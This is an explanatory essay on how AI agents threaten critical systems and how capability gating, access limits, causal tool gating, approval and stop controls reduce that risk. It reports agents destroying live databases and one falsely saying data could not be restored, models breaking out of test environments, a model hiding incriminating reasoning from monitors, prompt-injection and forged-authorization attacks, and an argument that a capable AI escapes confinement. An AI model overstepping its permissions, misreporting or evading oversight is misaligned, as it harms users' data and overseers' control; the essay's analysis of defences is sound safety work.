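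The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases keep the agent's mistakes away from live data even when it ignores an instruction such as the code freeze.

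Similar accidents continued in 2026:

- In April, an agent erased three months of customer data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. Its founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude Opus model it was using, while many people online blamed him, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*.
- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported.
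- In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. It had access to the production server, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a reason to look for such cases. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of agents in use.

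The four accidents above are relevant to critical systems, although none involved a pump or a breaker. In each, the agent could change something valuable, and nothing independent of the agent stopped it in time. A software company can often recover from such an accident with a backup. A backup can also restore a water company's customer records, but it can't repair a flooded street, so the company needs a system that acts before the damage.

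### An AI given control, or an attacker with an AI?

All these agents had permission to use the systems they damaged. An attacker could also use AI to break into a waterworks, even if the water company had never bought any AI. Limits on the company's own agents would not stop that attacker. The company needs ordinary defenses, such as strong passwords and separate office and plant networks, and it may also benefit if AI developers withhold the models that are best at hacking.

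*CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), from WaterISAC, a security group for water utilities, warns that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems, but gives no figure for how many of them use AI.

A company that connects an agent to its plant faces both dangers at once, because an attacker may then hijack the agent by prompt injection. This is one reason CISA and its partners don't want AI permanently connected to the plant. The Medicare case fits neither description, since nobody gave OpenAI's agent control of the private part of the portal and nobody is known to have told it to break in.

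An independent safety system helps protect against both a faulty AI and an attacker, as long as neither can access it. In 2017, human attackers put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which is how its owners discovered the attack.

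## Does withholding powerful AI abilities reduce the risk?

Few people could have attacked the safety controllers of that Saudi plant. An AI that is good at hacking could let many more people carry out such attacks, including people with little training. Capability gating is meant to prevent this. The evidence from 2026 suggests that gating makes attacks by outsiders less likely, but only for months at a time, and that it does little to limit what a model does inside the company that built it.

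### Three places to withhold an ability

A developer can start by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. People can't easily get a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious if it wasn't trained on that information, even if they steal the model. But this works better for narrow knowledge than for general skills. Finding a weakness in a program takes much the same ability as repairing one. AISI thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Removing the hacking skill would probably make the model much worse at programming too. An agent with internet access could also look up many of the facts left out of its training data.

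The developer can instead leave the ability in the model and restrict who may use it. For example, it might give a bank's security team an account after checking who they are and why they want access. How well this protects the public depends on how well those checks work and how carefully customers guard their passwords.

A developer can also sell the model to everyone and block certain requests. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, reads each request and stops the ones that look dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI models often lack the context to tell innocent requests from harmful ones. Classifiers have the same problem, so one strict enough to stop an attacker also stops a water company's engineer, and loosening it lets both through.

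### How a threshold works

Developers decide when to apply such limits by setting thresholds in advance. Each threshold consists of an ability, a test for it, and the safeguards the developer must have in place if a model passes it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

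OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattack capability. It rates a model "High" if the model removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model "Critical" if, with the right tools and no human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also rated "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

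OpenAI first runs automated tests with a preset pass mark, and may then bring in human experts. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. It treats the score as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get better work from a finished model. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

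The last step is the hardest for an outsider to check. Anyone can see whether a model passed a test, but the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI doesn't define that numerically. A committee of OpenAI's leaders makes a recommendation. Management, which also has a product to sell, then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

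Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. It called the program Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted users, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, which VKTR describes as the same underlying model, went on general sale, with restrictions on requests instead of users. Its classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model to copy this one). According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, a flagged request gets either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a message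 about the switch.

The research group Epoch AI tried to estimate how much ability Anthropic had been holding back. For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was two or three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because the testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

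Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in it. The rate of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was about 2.4 times the 2025 rate in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

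CyScenarioBench, a benchmark built by the testing company Irregular, gives an idea of what Fable 5's safeguards take away. A model has to carry out a simulated attack from start to finish. The Claude scores below come from Epoch AI, and the OpenAI scores from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Who could use it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General public; also answers flagged Fable 5 requests | 16.6% |
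| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public, with safeguards | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted users | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General public, with safeguards; advanced cyber work for approved users | 59% |

A user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 therefore gets a model that succeeds less than half as often as Mythos 5. That is a real reduction, but it leaves much of the ability in place. The last row shows a bigger problem for the strategy. By September, OpenAI was selling the public a model that scored twice as high as the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April, and only safeguards kept ordinary users from using its full ability.

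Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fall back on the older model. That figure measures how rarely the safeguards inconvenience people, not how many attackers they catch. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including every attacker's. Then 499 of every 500 flagged sessions are innocent. This may be acceptable if innocent users get somewhat worse answers, but it is harder to justify if the user is a security engineer responding to an attack.

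### A model rated Critical goes on sale

On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It tightened its internal controls without waiting for proof, which it had by September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On September 3, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release, 27 days after the first warning.

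OpenAI relied mainly on blocking requests. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have nearly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds should be lower, because separate classifiers also check the traffic and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

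In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a revision on August 18 but rated Astra two weeks later using the 2025 definition. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, while smaller work continued. Whether these pauses satisfied the framework's rule about halting development depends on whether the new internal controls count as the Critical standard, which the framework had not specified, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

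AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, provided outside evidence for the rating. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI sees the results as a sign of how fast AI cyber abilities have advanced since April. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

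The test comes closest to the second half of OpenAI's definition, a start-to-finish attack on a hardened target. It was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' ability, not how well OpenAI keeps that ability from the public. A model can be rated Critical and still fail to break into some systems. Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware.

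### Does the delay help?

Restricting a model to vetted users reduces the number of people who could misuse it. If, hypothetically, one user in 100,000 would try a serious attack, a model with 100 million users would have a thousand would-be attackers, while one with 10,000 users would probably have none. The estimate for the smaller group assumes that nobody else gets in, but an unauthorized group reportedly gained access to what VKTR called Anthropic's most dangerous AI within days of its launch.

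Defenders seem to have used the time. From June to September, software makers issued fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. He also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

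Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed this largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). One would expect this both if gating were keeping the strongest models away from criminals and if criminals found the cheap models good enough, so it is weak evidence either way. The illegal resale is clearer evidence that people can get around restrictions on who may use a model.

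### The developer's own use

Anthropic used Mythos Preview before any outsider did. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use across research, model training and security, some of it without frequent human involvement, and says the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." Keeping the model from the public did not lower that risk. The agents in the summer's test incidents also belonged to developers and testers who had access to the gated abilities and had switched the filters off.

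A Critical rating applies during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a lot for a company short of computing power. These measures are sensible, but they limit and monitor what a model does and don't withhold the ability from anybody. They also depend on monitors that can detect what the model is doing. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

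### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

OpenAI concedes that its limits on Astra will block some legitimate security work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An attacker can ignore the rules and buy stolen access, but a hospital's security team can't. The NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks defenders are already less free than attackers to use AI.

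Programs for vetted defenders partly answer this objection. They have mostly started with large companies, though a small water company benefits indirectly if the makers of its software take part. Epoch AI's findings suggest a second answer. If older models were already good at finding flaws, and the big advance was in exploiting them, then restricting access to Mythos Preview withheld more from attackers than from defenders. But defenders also use exploits, to confirm that a suspected flaw is real before they spend days repairing it. Epoch AI thinks this was one of the model's main practical advantages for them.

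Withholding a model also makes the developer's claims about it harder to check. A skeptic quoted by Gary Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained, "You can't evaluate it yourself." AISI has since addressed much of that complaint by testing Mythos Preview, but only because Anthropic gave it access.

### Open-weight models catch up

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately. The developer can no longer screen users, block requests or take the model back, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse some requests. One company's limits on access therefore work only until somebody publishes an equally good model.

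AISI measured this delay in the summer of 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier on short cyber tasks. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Refusals barely slowed the tests. The open models were cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse.

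If the gap of four to seven months also held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and early November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open models stay four to seven months behind the trend itself, they would catch up between March and June 2027. The calculation mixes two measures of ability, and AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open models will reproduce that spring's jumps. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3, a newer model whose weights were due out at the end of July.

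Defenders of gating reply that a temporary advantage is still useful, because a flaw fixed in time stays fixed, however good the next open model is. Developers of open models could also test for dangerous abilities before publishing and leave some knowledge out of training. AISI thinks combining such methods could reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

Competition can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. The reasoning is fair, since withholding an ability protects nobody if everyone already has it. But the rule also lets the least careful developer affect how careful the others are.

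The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can update their systems. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days. A water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a valve controller, and some old controllers will never get an update. A head start of four to seven months may be too short to make much difference for such equipment.

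## Does limiting what an AI can act on reduce the risk?

The evidence suggests that limiting what an AI can act on (limited actuation) reduces the risk, especially from mistakes and hijacking, provided that software outside the model enforces the limits. For example, a water company whose valve controllers are too old to update can still restrict which computers may send them commands, and it can do this without knowing how capable the next model will be. Such limits also block or delay some legitimate work. The most familiar one, asking a person to approve each action, becomes less effective the more often an agent asks.

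### The main limits

No single limit deals with mistakes, misuse, hijacking, overstepping and feedback loops alike.

| Limit | Example at the water company | Helps most against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent reads the pressure gauges but can't change a setting | Mistakes, hijacking | It leaks what it reads or reports something false |
| Approved list of sites and tools | The agent can use the supplier's website and the billing program, and nothing else | Hijacking, overstepping | An approved site or tool has uses nobody considered |
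| Sandbox | The agent tries out a new pump program on a copy of the control system | Mistakes, overstepping | The copy has a connection nobody knew about |
| Spending and rate caps | The agent can pay out $5,000 a day and start each pump once every ten minutes | Feedback loops, repeated mistakes | A single action within the cap does the damage |
| Reversible actions | Schedule changes take effect after an hour, and staff can cancel them | Mistakes | Nobody notices within the hour |
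| Human authorization | An engineer approves each valve movement | Mistakes, hijacking, overstepping | The engineer approves without looking |
| Stop control | The duty engineer can cut the agent off | Overstepping, feedback loops | The harm comes before anyone uses it |

Misuse by someone with authority is the hardest to prevent. An engineer who is authorized to open a valve can tell the agent to open it, and most of these limits won't block the command. Requiring a second person's approval would help, as it does with large bank payments.

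An approved list is safer than a list of bans because it also blocks whatever nobody thought to ban. None of the bans that Anthropic gave the model behind the false police tip covered submitting a form. Software that allowed the model only to read pages would have blocked the form anyway. But a site that is safe for one purpose may not be safe for another, so a useful list has to name actions as well as sites. For PyPI, where Mythos 5 published software, the list would let an agent download software but not publish it.

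Caps work even when nobody understands the fault, so an automatic stop would have helped Knight Capital a great deal. They are also one of the few limits that help when every agent is doing what its owner asked. If twenty water companies' agents could start each pump only once every ten minutes, the load on the power grid would swing more slowly. All twenty companies' pumps could still start together, though, so the grid operator might also want the companies to stagger them.

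### Instructions and hard limits

A developer can tell an agent not to do something, which makes it less likely to try. The developer can also remove the agent's means of doing it by setting a hard limit, which software enforces so that an attempt fails whatever the model decides.

Instructions are easy to give and sometimes work very well, but their effect can fade. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its task's limits, the effect faded within three turns. Blocking a network connection, by contrast, doesn't become less effective as the conversation gets longer.

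Goel tried both approaches on his small GPT-5.1 agent, with ten runs before and ten runs after each change. Removing the tool that could run any command cut the agent's needless use of it from four runs to none. Removing passwords and other secrets from the agent's environment cut leaks from ten runs to none. To make the agent less likely to obey planted instructions, he also tried to filter them out of the files it read, but it still followed them in five runs, down from nine.

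Zero in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of about one in four, so this is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The safeguards' effects on the agent's work varied a good deal. Without the command tool, the agent finished its task in six runs instead of seven. The text filter added nearly 54 minutes to the recorded time because the agent kept trying to retrieve what the filter had removed. Another safeguard, which checked scripts before they ran, cut the time by about three and a half minutes because the agent explored less.

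Hard limits can enforce only what somebody has specified, while an instruction such as "Leave outsiders alone" also covers situations its writer never imagined. It makes sense to use both, and to rely on the hard limit wherever a single failure would be serious.

### Least privilege in the Singapore Consensus

Before removing an agent's means to act, somebody has to decide which ones its job requires. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) sets out current guidance. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job requires.

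The traditional version of the rule gives an employee or program a fixed set of permissions. Bengio and colleagues want an agent to have only the permissions its current task needs, and they want those permissions to change when the task does. If the agent needs more, somebody has to grant it explicitly. A fixed set would have to cover every job the agent does, and one agent may do several quite different jobs in an hour.

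At the water company, for instance, the agent that paid the invoice could open the valve only because it also had permission to run the pumps. If it could use only the payment system while paying bills, the planted line might fool it just as easily, but it would have no way to open the valve.

Responsibility for limiting an agent's access is split among the developer, who builds the checks, the company using the agent, which decides what each task requires, and the cloud provider, which supplies an isolated place to run it. With open-source agents, much of this work shifts to the user. Huawei Cloud warned users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, that it runs with their own permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it gets control of the whole machine. It also cautioned them "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

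Bengio and colleagues found unusually wide agreement on least privilege, which means giving an AI only the access its task requires. Official bodies in Singapore, the United States and China give similar advice, but none of it is yet enforceable regulation. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This applies to AISI's tests in July, where the agents needed the internet only to download tools but had access to all of it.

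The companion report covers agents that are hijacked, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work as built and pursue misaligned goals. Least privilege also limits what a misaligned agent can reach, but such an agent may look for gaps in its permissions, whereas an agent that has made a mistake has no reason to.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Setting permissions by hand for every step of every task would take far too long. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes an automated method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which hides a risky tool from the agent until the goal requires that tool and a trusted source has authorized its use. The method doesn't require changing the model.

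Every tool has a contract, a short record with six entries:

- a description of the tool
- the facts that must be true before it can run, called R
- the facts that become true after it runs, called E
- its cost, which is one per step in the tests
- its risk level, which is low, medium or high
- the authorizations it needs, called α

Tools that only read are low-risk. Tools that make reversible changes, such as moving a file, are medium-risk. Tools are high-risk if their effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or if they transfer something of value. The contract for opening the water company's valve might require the valve's number and an authorization called "engineer confirmed", list "valve open" as the effect, and set the risk level to high.

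A program outside the model keeps a list of the facts that are true at the moment, called the state, s. A medium- or high-risk tool is admissible, meaning that the agent may see it, only if

R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. So the valve tool stays hidden until the state contains both the valve's number and the engineer's confirmation.

The program also has to choose a route to the goal. It gives each possible sequence of tools a score and picks the lowest:

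score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1, and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets λ (lambda), which determines how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risk.

Suppose the company asks its agent to find out whether the valve still works. The quick way takes two steps, looking up the valve's number and opening it. The slow way takes five steps, all of them reading: the number, the last inspection report, the motor's log, and the flow records on either side of the valve. The quick way scores 2 + 4λ, and the slow way scores 5 for any λ. The program chooses the lower score, so it takes the slow way when λ is above 0.75. For example, the quick way scores 4 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 2, so the program chooses it only in the first case.

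Once the program has a route, it shows the agent only the next tool or tools on that route and hides any risky tool that lacks authorization. If no tools remain, it offers the least risky tool that can obtain the missing authorization, such as one that requests confirmation. If no trusted tool can obtain it, the program offers no risky action and requests human help.

A low λ therefore doesn't open the valve. The program may choose the quick route, but the valve tool stays hidden unless the engineer confirms, so the agent may get stuck. In this design, the authorization check provides most of the safety, and λ mainly determines how often the agent finds a way to finish the job.

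### What the tests found

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful when the agent isn't authorized to use it. They wrote three versions of a prompt injection for each of these 80 tasks, making 240 attacks.

The researchers first used a simple program in place of a model. The program obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool needed to carry it out, which makes it the worst case for a defense. They compared their method with four other ways of choosing which tools an agent sees.

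| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step, on average | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those next on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

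Showing the AI only tools that matched the request hid about nine in ten of the risky ones, but every attack still succeeded. Showing it only the next tool on the shortest route removed most of the danger, and the authorization check removed the rest.

In the λ = 0.5 row, a badly chosen setting left the agent stuck on 20 tasks, half of those that actually required a risky action. An operator seeing that failure rate might well switch the whole system off.

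Iyer and Babu then tested seven real models: Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and three of Amazon's Nova models. When the models saw the next tool on the shortest route, each made the dangerous call in 25% of the attacks. With causal gating at λ = 2, none did. All seven still completed every task that required an authorized risky action, and they processed about 17% more text per task on average.

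All seven models had the same 25% rate because the shortest-route method exposed the dangerous tool in 20 of the benchmark's 80 tasks, so the rate is not good evidence that the models are equally gullible. Iyer and Babu also made the models pick one of the visible tools wherever the service allowed it, so a model that saw only the dangerous tool may have had no way to decline. The zero is close to true by definition, because an agent can't call a tool that the surrounding program won't run. The test mainly confirms that the software hides what it should, which is useful, but it doesn't show how often real companies would write the contracts correctly. Nobody has yet run the method on an independent benchmark.

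### Forged authorization and wrong labels

The guarantee fails if an attacker can forge the authorization. The program checks only whether "engineer confirmed" is in the state, so it cannot distinguish a real confirmation from a forged one. Iyer and Babu ran another 240 attacks in which the planted text itself added the authorization, and the success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as with no authorization check.

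They therefore divide tools into those that may create an authorization, such as a confirmation screen, and those that bring in outside text, which may not. If someone sends an email claiming that the engineer has agreed, it should then have no effect. This resembles Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, because permission has to come from somebody who holds it. A reviewer can check the rule by reading the contracts, without predicting what the model will do.

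An agent can still cause harm when its authorization is genuine. If it has permission to pay the supplier, planted text may persuade it to use a different account number, and the method doesn't prevent that. In the benchmark, reading an email is also enough to authorize deleting it. Iyer and Babu count the reading tool as trusted because they say it relies on verified data or the user's own action, but most companies would probably want a person to confirm the deletion.

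The risk labels matter just as much. If editing the water company's maintenance schedule can open the valve, the tool that edits it should have the same label as the valve. Someone at the company could reasonably label that tool medium-risk instead, since staff can change a schedule back. Iyer and Babu advise choosing the higher label when in doubt, but they accept that labels on individual tools can't capture harm from using several in sequence.

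### Approval fatigue

An engineer who clicks "confirm" without reading the request has still authorized the action. People do this when an agent asks them to approve too many harmless actions, a problem security specialists call approval fatigue. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, each named it as a core vulnerability in their advice to the US government.

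Suppose the water company's agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. An engineer who spends 30 seconds on each request would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day reviewing them and would see a harmful one about every 50 days. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. If the agent asked only before moving equipment or money, and those were one action in 20, the engineer would get ten requests a day and spend five minutes on them. If all the harmful actions were in that group, one request in 500 would be harmful. Harmful requests would still be rare, but it would be much more reasonable to expect a person to look for them.

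The numbers are invented, but developers have moved in this direction. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Singapore's government guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for any others the user chooses. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked the user to confirm before it took actions with real consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

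Sending reviewers fewer requests also requires someone to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, so a wrong label does as much damage here as in causal gating. Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

Approving actions one at a time also doesn't show a person where a long job is heading, as OpenAI warns. The person can approve the plan beforehand, but then has to trust the agent to follow it.

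Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Bengio and colleagues. These users may have learned where problems tend to occur, and watching for those problems could be a better use of their attention than approving every action. This works well for a document, which they can correct afterwards, but less well for a valve, because water may already be flowing by the time somebody interrupts.

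### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Relying on interruption requires a stop control that works. Bengio and colleagues say it should run outside the agent's decision-making, where the agent can't tamper with it, much as a chemical plant keeps its safety system separate from the controller. They also describe responses short of a full shutdown. An operator might first slow the agent down, then cut it off from sensitive systems, and end the job only if that fails. Milder options make it easier to act on a suspicion, because a false alarm is less disruptive.

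Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that a person can reverse each group as a unit. A person can reverse an edited schedule this way, but not an email that someone has already read. A halt can also cause harm, such as when the agent has opened one valve and was about to close another, so whoever installs the stop control also has to decide what state the equipment should go to afterwards.

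### OpenAI's network limits and 35-second halt

After its models broke out of a test environment in July, OpenAI built both kinds of control for its own research: strict limits on access and a fast stop. In August it reviewed its research jobs one at a time before letting them resume, and kept some paused until it could move them somewhere more secure, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes how OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that taking over one job doesn't give a model access to the internet or to internal networks.

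On October 23, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved its most advanced training and evaluation offline. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now work with a stored copy of the web. This is a strong form of read-only access, because an agent can't use a stored page to deceive the site's maintainer or submit a form that reaches the police. However, stored pages go out of date, and a model can't use them to practice tasks that require a live website to respond.

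The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three barriers that OpenAI places around a model in training. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates its work from the real computer, and a network boundary cuts the group of machines off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out the whole system.

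The stop control, Control Room, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that the monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When the agent next calls the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software refuses the call and the agent can't continue.

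The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks all such calls until Control Room is working again. This is safer than letting the calls through, but it also halts harmless research. The halt covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, even if a researcher forgets to build a stop function into a program.

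Control Room is a real improvement, but it shortens only the last part of the delay in stopping an AI, because its 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. On September 20, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. If most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

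A large group of agents can also do a lot in the 35 seconds between the order to stop and the halt. OpenAI gave the example of having 10,000 agents work together on a mathematics problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they could take 35,000 actions in that time. That is tolerable if the agents have no connection to the outside world, but not if they are running pumps.

The network limits apply only while a model is in research. Before release, OpenAI lets its staff use the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal chat, source code and parts of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It tests the model's alignment first, monitors everything the model does, and by default requires staff who use its coding agent to turn on a program that checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.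 The agent needs wide access to be useful at this stage, so the remaining limits mostly apply to individual actions.

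## Can a capable AI get round the limits?

People design all of these limits, from read-only access to OpenAI's 35-second halt, and a capable AI might find their mistakes. Long before any AI was capable enough to need confining, some researchers concluded that no limit would hold a sufficiently capable one. In 2026, models got past limits that OpenAI had built to hold them, which partly supports that conclusion. But imperfect limits still reduce the risk, and a mathematical proof that seems to rule out containment shows something much narrower. Whether a limit holds also depends heavily on how many attempts the AI gets.

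### The argument against confinement

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI is useful only if what it produces affects somebody or something outside it.
2. The people and software that its output passes through have flaws.
3. A more capable AI finds more of those flaws.

If all three are true, an AI that is capable enough and keeps looking should eventually find a way out.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers imagined researchers who build an AI inside a virtual world, study it there, and connect it to the real world only once satisfied that it is benign. In the ideal version, which he called "leakproof", no information gets out. He thought this ideal was either impossible or pointless, because researchers learn nothing from an AI they can't observe, and observing it lets information out. They will also keep some means of releasing the AI, because many of its benefits depend on release,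 so it could get out by influencing them. Chalmers expected an AI far beyond human intelligence to work out what would persuade them. It might not even need to talk to them if it knew they were watching what it did.

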